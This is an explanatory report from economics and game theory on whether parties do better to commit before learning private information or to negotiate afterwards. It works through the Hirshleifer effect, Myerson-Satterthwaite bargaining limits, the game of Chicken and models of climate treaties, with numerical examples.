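# Committing before learning or negotiating afterwards: the timing of agreements, promises and threats

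## What is the choice between committing first and negotiating later?

Parties whose interests partly conflict, such as a buyer and a seller or two governments that share a river, can commit to how they will treat one another while they still know little about how things will turn out, or they can wait to find out and then negotiate. Economists who study information and contracts have worked on this choice, as have moral philosophers interested in fair agreements and game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide. More recently, it has come up in research on AI agents that might bind themselves by altering their own code. Committing early can spread risk and deter an aggressor, but it can also lock in a mistake or leave two parties bound to demands that cannot both be met.

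### Who knows what, and when

Two farmers draw water from the same river. In winter neither knows how much water either farm will need in summer. They have only their priors, the probabilities an agent holds before the information in question arrives. In spring each farmer tests the soil at home and learns that farm's need, but not the neighbour's. By early summer both farmers know both needs, and then they open the sluices.

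Economists call the winter stage *ex ante*, the spring stage *interim* and the early summer stage *ex post*. The farmers can strike an agreement at any stage and, if both consent, replace it later, which is called renegotiation. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of course notes, gives a different calculation for each stage. A party always calculates its expected utility, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, but at each later stage it averages over fewer possibilities.

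| Stage | Own private facts | The other's private facts | What a party averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | unknown | unknown | everything, using the prior |
| Interim | known | unknown | the other's facts, given one's own |
| Ex post | known | known | nothing |

The notes also assume that both parties start from the same prior, so any later difference in their beliefs comes from a difference in information. This is a strong assumption, as the notes say.

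The stage matters for judging an agreement as well as for making it. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguished six senses in which a rule can be efficient, depending partly on the stage at which welfare is measured. They gave an example of a rule that is efficient, given people's incentives to hide what they know, but that everyone might vote to reject. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how private information interacts with the timing of the parties' commitment.

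### Plans, commitments and threats

In winter, a farmer can write down a plan for two days of water if the soil turns out dry and one day if it does not. Game theorists call such a contingent plan a strategy. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the concept's central place in game theory to John von Neumann, who argued in 1928 that any game, however many moves it has, reduces to a single round in which all the players choose their strategies at once. This reduction is convenient, but as Myerson says, it tends to hide questions of information and timing.

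Timing doesn't matter in one situation, when the neighbour will stick to the same plan whatever this farmer does. Choosing a plan in winter is then equivalent to choosing an action in spring, so the farmer would gain nothing by committing early. A proof from Brown University uses averaging. A plan's value in winter is the average of its values in spring over all the soils the farmer might find, so the best winter plan must also be the best one for every soil that has some chance of turning up.

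A commitment, unlike a plan, fixes or restricts one's later choices, or attaches a penalty to some of them. In the classic treatment, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so simply insisting on $16,000 is unlikely to work. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third person, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than it is worth to them, so the seller must either accept $16,000 or keep the house. The tactic fails if the seller cannot see the bet or does not understand it. It may also fail if the seller can find the third person and pay them to release the buyer.

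A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies, even though carrying it out would leave oneself worse off. A shop that announces it will match a rival's price cut is only reporting what it would want to do anyway. But a driver who threatens to ram any car that fails to give way will not want to do so, either before the event or after it. Schelling points out that the driver still has a reason to become *bound* to do it, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. Promises raise the same difficulty, because once the other party has done its part, keeping the promise brings a loss and no further return.

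### What free information is worth to a lone agent

The case for waiting is very strong when a farmer has no neighbour to consider. Suppose the farmer must choose between a thirsty crop, worth 10 in a wet summer and 0 in a dry one, and a hardy crop worth 4 either way. Wet and dry summers are equally likely. If the farmer chooses now, the thirsty crop is the better choice, with an expected value of 5. If the farmer can wait for a free, perfect forecast, they can plant the thirsty crop when it predicts a wet summer and the hardy crop when it predicts a dry one. The expected value is then half of 10 plus half of 4, which is 7, so the forecast is worth 2.

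The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected utility of an agent who can still ignore it. The proof can be read off a table in which each cell holds a crop's payoff multiplied by the probability of the forecast in that column.

| | Forecast wet | Forecast dry | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty crop | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Hardy crop | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best in each column | 5 | 2 | 7 |

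An uninformed farmer has to pick one row and take its total. An informed farmer picks the best cell in each column. Picking the same row every time is still allowed, so the informed farmer can always do at least as well. If f(j,k) is the entry for act j and result k, then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

The gain is zero when the same act is best whatever the result. A forecast that is right 80 percent of the time still raises the farmer's expectation from 5 to 6. One that is right 55 percent of the time adds nothing, because even after hearing "dry" the farmer expects 4.5 from the thirsty crop and 4 from the hardy one, and so plants the thirsty crop.

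Good had several forerunners. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson, besides the better-known versions by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. That so many people reached the result separately is some reason to think it is central to what rational choice means. But the result depends on conditions, which *The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms) sets out. Looking must cost nothing and must not change the world, as it does when a film comedian cited by Skyrms lights a match to make sure it is dry. The agent must also be certain of drawing the right conclusion from the evidence and then choosing the best act.

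That last condition often fails. A smoker who wants to quit and expects to want a cigarette tomorrow may do better to throw the packet away tonight, even though this only removes an option. Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, credits Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, with the first theoretical explanation of why people bind themselves like this. Strotz's explanation is that people discount delayed rewards in a way that makes their preferences shift as the moment of choice approaches. Long before Strotz, the economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the poor bought coal and alcohol in small quantities, at higher prices, to avoid keeping a stock at home.

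Views about fairness give another reason to settle things early. On one such view, a coin toss is an acceptable way to allot the one dry barn only if the farmers agree to it before the coin lands. Someone with this view wants the agreement made before anyone knows the result because they think that makes it fairer. Good's theorem does not bear on this reason, since it concerns only one agent's expected utility.

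Everything else that speaks for binding oneself early has to come from other agents. (Skyrms notes that the theorem also fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which rates an act partly by what the act is evidence of. But the case Skyrms uses to show it involves someone who predicts the agent's choice, so another agent is present there too.)

### How other agents can make knowledge costly

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the reversal with two firms that make the same product and each choose how much to produce. Suppose, for example, that the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same moment, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm instead watches the first one choose, the first makes 6 units and the second's best reply is 3. The first firm then earns 18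 and the second earns 9, which is 7 less than it earned without the information.

Once the first firm has made 6, the second earns 9 by making 3 and only 8 by making 4 as before, so it has a reason not to ignore what it saw. The first firm knows this. If it believed that the second would make 4 no matter what, its own best choice would be to go back to 4. The second firm's problem is that it cannot credibly ignore the information, and Good's proof relied on the ability to do so.

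Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to this framing. The usual argument compares the equilibria of two different games, one where the second firm can look and one where it cannot. (An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone.) Neyman argues that the comparison should be made within one larger game, and shows that a player in that game cannot be worse off for having its own information refined while everyone else's stays the same. This seems right, and it identifies the harm more exactly. The second firm is hurt by the first firm's knowledge that it will look. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, use examples to reach a compatible view. They show that information can help both players, only the one who receives it, or only the one who does not, or can hurt both. They conclude that the effect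 depends on who knows what about whom.

If knowledge can weaken a party, arranging not to have it can serve as a commitment. In an example from *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020), an executive must decide whether to close a branch that is viable with probability 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and wants it kept open regardless. If the executive watches the manager's investment decisions directly, the manager of a failing branch copies what a healthy branch would do, so the executive learns nothing and decides correctly 2/3 of the time. If the executive instead relies on a go-between who reports a failure to invest only half the time, the manager of a failing branch no longer has a reason to pretend, and the executive decides correctly 5/6 of the time. Whitmeyer proves that in games of this type, where the observer has two possible actions, choosing how much to see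 can do as well as a binding promise about how to respond.

### Chicken

Chicken is the simplest game in which all this matters. Two drivers, Ada and Ben, head straight for each other. Each wants the other to yield, and both lose most if neither does. The payoffs of 0, −1 and −10 below follow *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin. The −0.5 makes swerving together slightly better than swerving alone. Ada's payoff comes first.

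| | Ben swerves | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Ada dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Say Ada visibly locks the steering wheel straight ahead. Ben now gets −1 for swerving or −10 for going straight, so Ben swerves and Ada gets 0. Swerving is the correct choice given what Ben has seen.

If Ben had been unable to see Ada's wheel, and Ada had known this, locking it could not have influenced Ben, and the two would in effect have chosen at the same moment. That game has three equilibria. Ada dares and Ben swerves, or the reverse, or each dares with probability 1/19 and expects about −0.53. Ben therefore gets −1, 0 or −0.53, compared with a certain −1 when he can see the wheel. He is never worse off for being unable to see, and in two of the equilibria he is better off. But Ada has to know that Ben can't see. If she wrongly thinks he can, she will lock the wheel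 and Ben may drive straight into her. Schelling describes the same hazard in bargaining by letter, where each side may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, so that no sale takes place.

Kokotajlo (2019) stresses in *The Commitment Races problem* that being first depends on who learns about whose commitment, which gives both drivers a motive to hurry. A driver can even be first in this sense while moving second. Macé and colleagues describe a driver, Alice, whose opponent moves before her but predicts her perfectly. If she plans to dare whatever she sees, the opponent foresees this and swerves, and she gets 0. If she plans to swerve on seeing the opponent dare, the opponent dares and she gets −1. Her best plan ex ante is therefore to dare whatever she sees, even though swerving would be better for her if she ever did see the opponent dare.

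Macé and colleagues then add a reckless opponent who dares no matter what. Suppose Alice meets that opponent with probability p and cannot tell which kind she is facing. Always daring gives her an expected payoff of −10p, and swerving when the other dares gives her −1, so binding herself to dare is better as long as p is below one in ten. She would do better still if she could learn which opponent she faced before choosing, because she could then dare against the predictor and swerve against the reckless one, for an expected payoff of −p. With p at exactly one in ten, that knowledge would improve her expected payoff by 0.9. But if she waits for it without having bound herself, and her only evidence is the other car coming straight on, the predictor has every reason to drive straight on too.

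## Why can a deal be easier to reach before anyone knows who will gain?

In Chicken, a driver who can see is worse off because the opponent takes advantage of this ability. But information can also hurt two people who don't want to exploit each other, if they get it before signing an agreement that both would have welcomed.

### The Hirshleifer effect

A fair coin toss will decide whether Ada or Ben gets 100, and the other will get nothing. Both dislike risk, and each one's utility is the square root of the money they end up with, so the first 10 matters far more to them than the last 10. Before the toss, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, so each one's expected utility is 5. An even split would guarantee each of them 50, which has a utility of about 7.07, so both will agree to it before the toss.

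Now suppose the coin lands before they can talk, and Ada wins. Sharing would lower her utility from 10 to 7.07, so she refuses, and Ben has nothing to offer in return. Ben would have refused too if he had won. Before the toss, each therefore has an expected utility of only 5. The announcement, though free and perfectly accurate, lowers each one's expected utility by about 2.07. A sure 25 also has a utility of 5, so each would give up as much as half of their 50 to delay the announcement until they had signed.

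Good's theorem concerns an agent choosing alone, so this doesn't contradict it. The even split was a kind of insurance that needed the other person's consent. The news removes the winner's reason for consenting, and the loser can't restore that reason by ignoring what they heard.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits the economist Jacques Drèze with first noticing that information can have a negative value, and Hirshleifer with working the argument out for a whole economy.

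In Hirshleifer's example economy, the only good is corn. Everyone has 100 units now, and next year will have 200 if the season is good (probability 0.6) or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn but cannot store or plant any. Someone who secretly learns which season is coming can sell the claims that will be worthless and buy the ones that will pay out. This raises their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if they speculate with all their wealth and then publish the news. If everyone learns at the same time, prices adjust, nobody has a reason to trade, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

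The news is worthless to this community because its members are all alike and have no risks to share. When people own different things, an announcement made before they trade exposes each of them to the risk that their own property will turn out to be worth little. Hirshleifer shows that risk-averse people would then pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. If they have already traded to the positions they want, the same news does no harm. But each of them would still profit from being the only one to learn the news early, so everybody is tempted to break an agreement not to look.

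Hatchondo gives two examples that may show the effect. In a survey of people whose relatives had a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, 57 percent turned down a free genetic test. The possibility of losing health insurance was one of several reasons listed, so 57 percent is an upper limit on the share who refused because of it. The second example is from financial markets, where traders in interest rate futures were unusually active on the day before scheduled meetings of the US Federal Reserve, but not before two surprise rate cuts in 2001. If some of that activity is people insuring themselves against a change in rates, they had no chance to do so before the surprise cuts.

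### News that people can act on

Ada and Ben could use the result of the toss only to refuse to share. Suppose instead that an early announcement gives the loser time to find other work. If that work pays about 17, each has an expected utility of 7.07 (the average of 10 and 4.14), the same as the even split gave. If it pays more, they are better off hearing the news early than never hearing it. They would do better still to sign first and hear the news afterwards. With the work paying about 17, they would have about 117 to share, for a utility of 7.65 each, provided the loser still takes the work when half the pay goes to the other person.

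Hirshleifer had already made a similar exception for production. If planting a unit of corn now can yield 2.5 extra units in either the good season or the bad one, but not both, a public forecast lets everyone plant for the season that is coming.

Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, model both the gain and the loss from information. Everyone owns some capital, such as a machine, whose productivity is uncertain, and nobody can enforce a contract whose payout depends on that productivity. While productivity is unknown, people can spread the risk by selling their capital at an average price and buying small amounts of everyone else's. Once productivity is public, they stop sharing risk this way, because each machine's price reflects its true productivity and working with someone else's machine carries an extra cost. But people can then choose how hard to work based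 on how productive their own machine is.

If people are risk-averse enough, publishing the facts leaves them worse off whenever changing how much they work is a poor substitute for trading capital. It is a poor substitute when labour contributes little to output, when extra work quickly becomes unpleasant, or when other people's capital is cheap to use. Even if the facts stay unpublished, people sell too little capital, because each seller ignores that their capital also helps the buyers to diversify. Gaballo and Ordoñez suggest subsidising these sales.

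Hatchondo adds another exception. In that model, people who have had bad luck infer that many others have too. They think a risky asset's market price is low because others are short of money, and conclude that the asset is a bargain. As a result, they keep risk they should sell to richer people. Better information brings everyone's beliefs closer together, which can restore more trade than the Hirshleifer effect destroys. A group therefore doesn't always gain from keeping its members ignorant until they have signed. Whether it does depends on what they could do with the knowledge and whether they already share the same beliefs.

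### The veil of uncertainty

Political economists have used the same idea to explain how people with opposed interests could agree on a constitution. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked why self-interested people would unanimously adopt a rule such as majority voting, under which each of them will sometimes lose. They answered that someone choosing a rule for many future votes can't tell which ones they will lose. Such a person weighs the expected harm from other people's decisions against the expected effort of reaching a decision. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm but increases the effort. The person looks for the rule that minimizes the two combined, so two people who would fight over a particular tax may well choose the same rule.

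Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan, in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), called this a veil of uncertainty. The ignorance behind it is real, unlike the imagined ignorance that John Harsanyi and John Rawls used to test whether a rule is fair. Brennan and Buchanan also argued that the more general and lasting a rule is, the less people can tell how it will affect them.

Suppose the coin will be tossed several times, each time for a new prize of 100 that the winner must spend at once, and Ada already knows that she has won the first toss. A rule that splits every prize evenly would leave her 2.93 worse off on that toss and an expected 2.07 better off on each of the others. She rejects the rule if there is only one more toss to come, but accepts it if there are two, because she then expects to be 1.21 better off overall.

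This works only if the later tosses are independent of the first. If whatever made Ada win will make her win again, a longer-lasting rule costs her more. The owner of a large estate today will probably still own it in ten years, so making a land tax permanent doesn't make the owner less sure of paying it. Much of what divides people in politics is similarly lasting. Governments negotiating a climate treaty, for example, know which of them have long, low coastlines. The veil probably works better for rules of procedure than for rules about who pays what.

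The veil can also be too thin even when nobody is certain who will win. If Ada's chance of winning is p, the gamble has a utility of 10p to her, and she rejects an even split once p is above about 0.71. She might still accept an uneven one. At p = 0.9 she would accept anything above 81, and Ben anything above 1, which leaves 18 to bargain over. At p = 0.99 less than 2 is left, and the cost of arguing could easily exceed that. Uneven splits are even harder to arrange in a constitution, since a general rule usually can't be adjusted to each person's prospects.

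Overconfidence is a bigger obstacle to a deal. If Ada and Ben each believe they have an 80 percent chance of winning, each insists on at least 64 of the 100 they have to share, so they cannot agree. They may then want to learn the outcome sooner. Hirshleifer describes a horse race that costs 100 to run, though finding out which horse is fastest is worth only 5 to society. Several owners, each sure their own horse will win, may still pay for it together.

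### When each side knows only its own value

The result of the toss has been public in all these cases. Suppose instead that Ada peeks at the coin before they sign, and Ben knows that she has peeked but not what she saw. She will refuse an even split if she has won, so if she accepts one, Ben can infer that he has won and should refuse too. At the interim stage, one side's willingness to deal can show that the deal is bad for the other.

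Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a general result about the cost of such private knowledge when a seller owns one object and a buyer may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, and regards the other's value as an independent random draw. The range of possible values for the seller overlaps with the range for the buyer, and any value within either range is possible. Both care only about their average gain in money. Under these conditions, no way of bargaining has an equilibrium with all of the following properties:

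- the object changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and only then
- each side, knowing its own value, expects at least not to lose by taking part
- no outsider contributes money.

The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and procedures that nobody has thought of yet. A mediator could reproduce the result of any of them by asking both sides for their values in private and then choosing the outcome their strategies would have led to. If those strategies were in equilibrium, neither side would have a reason to lie to the mediator. Economists call this the revelation principle, and it meant that Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to examine schemes in which neither side gains by lying.

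Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale went through, the average gain from trade would be 1/6. A buyer with value b would get the object with probability b, because that is the chance that the seller's value is lower. But this buyer could pretend to have a slightly lower value and trade almost as often, on the terms meant for a buyer with that value. For the buyer to report b truthfully, the buyer's expected gain has to rise with b at the rate b, so it must be at least b²/2. Averaged over all buyers, this is 1/6. Sellers must also get 1/6 on average, for the same reason. The two sides together need 1/3, but trade produces only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

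Without the outsider, some worthwhile sales have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible scheme lets the object change hands only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If d is the difference between the two values, the average gain is then

∫ d(1 − d) dd, taken from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64.

This is about 0.141, compared with the 0.167 that was possible. The two sides can reach it through a simple game in which they name prices at the same time and, if the buyer's price is higher, trade at the average. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in which the seller asks for 1/4 plus two thirds of their value and the buyer offers 1/12 plus two thirds of theirs. A seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, while a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a sale would have created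 a gain of 0.2.

In this example, 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail, but they are the least valuable ones and account for only 16 percent of the possible gain. Many pairs would accept that loss to avoid the trouble of an early contract. The loss may be smaller in other settings. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller values the item at either 1 or 4 and the buyer values it at either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then achieves every worthwhile sale, because neither side can gain by misstating its value. *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) shows that under some trading rules the market becomes more efficient as the number of traders grows, so the problem is more serious for two parties who have nobody else to deal with.

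### Signing before learning

Of the properties that cannot all hold together, only the second depends on when the deal is signed. It lets each side refuse the deal after learning its own value. If the buyer and seller sign before either knows its own value, and cannot back out later, they can achieve the full expected gain of 1/6.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, devised a mechanism that does this. Earlier economists had found payments that make honesty the best policy whatever the others do, but these usually left a surplus or deficit for an outsider to absorb. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet required only that honesty be best on average, given what each person believes about the others. The payments can then balance, provided the beliefs meet a certain condition, which holds when people's values are independent. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987),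 in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, explain the principle, which Kenneth Arrow also worked on. Each person receives the benefit their announcement is expected to bring everyone else, or pays the expected cost.

In the uniform case, a buyer who announces b gets the object whenever the seller's value is below b. On average this costs the seller b²/2, so the buyer pays that amount. A seller who announces s lets the buyer have the object whenever the buyer's value is above s, which is worth (1 − s²)/2 to the buyer on average, so the seller receives that amount. A fixed refund of 1/4 to the buyer makes the expected gains equal. Altogether, the buyer pays the seller

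1/4 + (b² − s²)/2

whether or not the object changes hands. If the result is negative, the seller pays the buyer. A buyer who exaggerates gets the object in a few extra cases, but these are all cases in which the seller values it more than the buyer really does, and the extra payment exceeds what the object is worth to the buyer. Honesty is therefore best, and every worthwhile sale takes place. Before learning anything, each side expects to gain 1/12.

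Once the two sides have learned their values, some buyers and sellers expect to lose from the agreement. A buyer with value b now expects b²/2 − 1/12, which is negative for any value below about 0.41. A seller whose value is above about 0.59 also expects to lose. Many of them would leave if they could. The buyer and seller in the worst positions each expect to lose 1/12, so keeping everyone in the agreement would require paying each side 1/12, or 1/6 in all, which is exactly the outside subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated.

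Pratt and Zeckhauser describe how Zeckhauser demonstrated the idea at Stanford by offering to sell Arrow a necktie. The audience helped to estimate how much Arrow might be willing to pay. Arrow would then pay Zeckhauser the buyer's expected surplus at the asking price, so Zeckhauser had no reason to ask for more than the tie was worth to him. Pratt and Zeckhauser explain that the method cannot work if only a factory knows how much its smoke will harm the neighbours on a given day, because the factory's own costs, which drive its behaviour, don't depend on that knowledge. It may also fail if one person's private information is a clue to another's, since each may then know more about the likely effects of their choices than whoever sets the payments.

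### Three dates for judging a rule

This report has used "efficient" in several senses, which Holmstrom and Myerson distinguished by when a rule is judged. A rule is ex ante efficient if no other feasible rule would give everyone a higher expected utility before they learn anything. It is interim efficient if no other feasible rule would be better for everyone whatever private facts each of them has learned. It is ex post efficient if no other feasible rule would be better for everyone once all the facts are out. Each test has two versions, depending on whether "feasible" takes account of people's incentives to lie, which gives the six senses of efficiency mentioned earlier. If the same rules are feasible in each case, the ex ante test is the most demanding, because a change that everyone would welcome whatever they had learned is one they would also welcome on average beforehand, but the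 reverse need not be true.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which the rule people want depends on when they choose it. An object is worth 0 or 80 to its seller and 100 or 20 to a buyer, with even odds in each case. Myerson calls a seller at 80 or a buyer at 20 "strong", because they can refuse more prices, and the others "weak". Two weak traders always trade at 50, and two strong ones never trade. When a strong trader meets a weak one, the rule fixes a price and a probability that the sale goes ahead. That probability must fall as the price gets better for the strong trader, or weak traders would pretend to be strong.

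| Weak trader's profit from a sale to or from a strong one | Chance of that sale | Strong trader expects | Weak trader expects | Either expects before learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5/6 | 0 | 33.33 | 16.67 |
| 10 | 5/8 | 3.13 | 28.13 | 15.63 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 5 | 25 | 15 |

Before they learn their values, both traders want the first rule. Afterwards, a strong trader wants the last rule and a weak trader still wants the first. All three rules are interim efficient, so once the traders know their values, a mediator cannot replace one rule with another without making somebody worse off. All three also miss some worthwhile sales. The first rule misses one with probability 1/12, and no rule that respects the traders' incentives and lets them refuse can do better. If the traders could bind themselves before learning their values, the expected-externality payments would bring each of them 17.5.

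Negotiating late over the rule itself also reveals information, since a trader who argues for the last row appears to be strong. Crawford found that such leaks can limit what people achieve when they contract after learning their private facts. But under at least one set of negotiating rules, they do as well as people who committed beforehand. Even those rules can't make possible the sales that Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled out, because their result holds under any bargaining rules that leave both sides free to refuse.

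Sometimes settling early who owns the object is enough. Myerson points out that if one person values it at 20 or 100 and the other at 0 or 80, a fixed price of 50 achieves every worthwhile sale, provided the first person owns it at the start. This goes against a common reading of the economist Ronald Coase, that initial ownership doesn't affect efficiency as long as people can trade freely. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found a similar dependence on the starting point. When the size of each side's gain or loss is known only to that side and is uniformly distributed, even the most efficient way of bargaining is biased towards leaving things as they are.

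Parties can also wait but limit what they find out. Li and Xu (2024), in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, study a project that needs the consent of two people, one of whom can investigate it first and may lie about the findings. Suppose there are three equally likely cases, in which the project would bring the investigator 5, 1 or −3 and the partner 2, −3 or 0, respectively. An investigator who learns exactly which case holds will propose the project in the first two and claim each time that it is the first. The partner would lose 0.5 on average by accepting, so the project never goes ahead. If the investigator instead uses a test that reveals only whether the first case holds, the investigator would lose 1 on average by going ahead after a negative result, and so proposes the project only after a positive one. The partner can therefore trust a proposal, and the project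 goes ahead in the first case.

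## Which kinds of knowledge are worth waiting for?

Scholars of international treaties have long disagreed about timing. Kolstad (2003) recounts in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that the economist Richard Cooper concluded from the history of treaties against contagious disease that governments cooperate only once most of the uncertainty is gone. The political scientist Oran Young argued instead that a treaty is easier to reach while no party knows its own net benefit.

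Cooper and Young seem to have had different unknowns in mind. The governments Cooper described disagreed about whether the proposed measures would work at all, which is uncertainty about the level of the gains from cooperating, whereas those Young described were uncertain how the gains would be distributed. Models of climate treaties can vary one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed.

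### Three countries and a treaty

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, compared negotiating before and after countries learn how much they will benefit from lower emissions. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, later extended the model to any number of countries. Country i's payoff is

Πᵢ = bᵢ Σₖ yₖ − cᵢyᵢ²/2,

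where yᵢ is its own cut in emissions, Σₖ yₖ is the total cut by all countries, bᵢ is its benefit from each unit of that total, and cᵢ sets how costly its own cuts are. Countries first decide whether to join a treaty and then how much to cut. Members choose the cuts that maximize their joint payoff, while each outsider looks after itself. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

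Suppose c is 1 for three countries, which have benefits of 1, 2 and 3 but don't know who has which. Each expects a benefit of 2. In a treaty of all three, each cuts 6, so the total is 18 and each expects 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one country left, it would cut 2 and the others would cut 4 each. The leaver would still expect 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, so it has no reason to leave.

If they learn their benefits first, the payoffs are as follows.

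| Country's benefit per unit | All three cooperate | It leaves, the other two stay | Nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Average | 18 | 17 | 9.67 |

The first country leaves because it would have to cut as much as the others but would get only one-third of the third country's benefit. The remaining pair then breaks up, because the second country would get 9.5 by staying and 10 alone. Na and Shin found that three countries with different benefits never form a full coalition if they negotiate after learning those benefits, and always do if they negotiate before. They concluded that better scientific information may have negative social value.

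The early treaty is less secure than this sounds, because staying and leaving are tied at 18 and it survives only because Finus and Pintassilgo assume that an indifferent country joins. It is more secure if the countries sign first and then learn their benefits before making any cuts. In that case, a country deciding whether to sign compares the averages in the table, 18 for joining and 17 for staying out. But the country that learns its benefit is 1 would then gain 10.5 by leaving, so the treaty has to be able to prevent it from leaving.

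### Level and distribution

Finus and Pintassilgo compare three timings. With full learning, countries know everything before they decide whether to join. With partial learning, they join first and find out before choosing their cuts. With no learning, they don't find out in time for either decision.

When only the distribution of benefits is uncertain and there are four or more countries, the stable treaty has three members under no learning or partial learning. Under full learning it has two, the countries with the highest benefits. Total payoffs are highest with no learning and lowest with full learning. Part of the loss comes from the smaller treaty, and part would occur even if membership stayed the same. If the three countries in the example act alone without knowing their benefits, each cuts 2, at a total cost of 6. If they know their benefits, they cut 1, 2 and 3, the same total,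 but at a cost of 7, because the cost of a cut rises faster than its size.

Suppose all three countries have the same benefit, which is equally likely to be 1 or 3. They form the full treaty whether or not they know which it is. If they don't know, each cuts 6 and expects a payoff of 18. If they do, each cuts 3 when the benefit is low and 9 when it is high, for payoffs of 4.5 and 40.5, which average 22.5. Learning the benefit is therefore worth 4.5 to each country. Partial learning captures all of this gain, so the countries can sign the treaty at once and only need to wait before fixing the size of their cuts.

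Finus and Pintassilgo also consider uncertainty about who can cut emissions cheaply. This uncertainty is about distribution too, but resolving it helps the members divide the cuts among themselves.

| What is uncertain | Side payments | Total expected payoff, with four or more countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | No | No learning is best, then partial, then full |
| Who benefits | Yes | No learning is best with up to nine countries, full learning from ten |
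| The common level of benefit | Not needed | Full and partial learning tie, and both beat no learning |
| Who can cut cheaply | No | Partial learning is best; full learning beats no learning from eight countries |
| Who can cut cheaply | Yes | Full and partial learning tie, and both beat no learning |

### Side payments

Side payments can save the late treaty among three countries. Together they get 54 by cooperating, while their payoffs from leaving add up to 51. The third country can therefore pay the first the 10.5 it needs to stay and still have 25.5, which is more than the 22.5 it would get by leaving.

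When there are many countries, differences between them become an advantage. A treaty lets its members spread the cuts evenly, which saves more money when they would have cut very different amounts on their own. Outsiders don't share in this saving, so it gives countries a reason to join. With nine or more countries, full learning with side payments can support treaties of more than three members, and with ten or more it gives the highest total payoff. The number ten shouldn't be taken too literally, because Finus and Pintassilgo give n countries the benefits 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, which makes larger groups more unequal too.

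Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, also allows side payments, and concludes that the timing of negotiations does not significantly affect whether all countries can cooperate. How the others respond when a country leaves matters more in this model. If they all go back to acting alone, a treaty of all countries is stable whether they negotiate early or late, however many there are. If the others continue to cooperate without the leaver, an early treaty of all countries fails once there are four or more, but a late one can survive if the benefits are unequal enough. For example, when four countries receive shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of the total benefit, the payoffs each would get as the only leaver add up to 2.25. Cooperation produces only 2, so the treaty fails. With shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the payoffs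 from leaving add up to 1.95, and the treaty can hold.

Kolstad doubts that countries would let an agreement collapse because one member left, since the others would probably do the best they could without that member. This objection seems fair, so Fujita's result for the softer response is probably more useful. In that case, negotiating late does at least as well as negotiating early, but only if the countries that gain most are willing to pay the others.

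### Bad news about the level

Learning the level of damage doesn't always help. In the simplest case of the model in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus, 2018), 20 identical countries each decide whether to emit one unit. Each unit is worth 1 to the country that emits it and damages every country equally. Treaty members stop emitting if the total damage to them from one unit is at least 1. The stable treaty is the smallest one that meets this condition, because if any member leaves, the others start emitting again.

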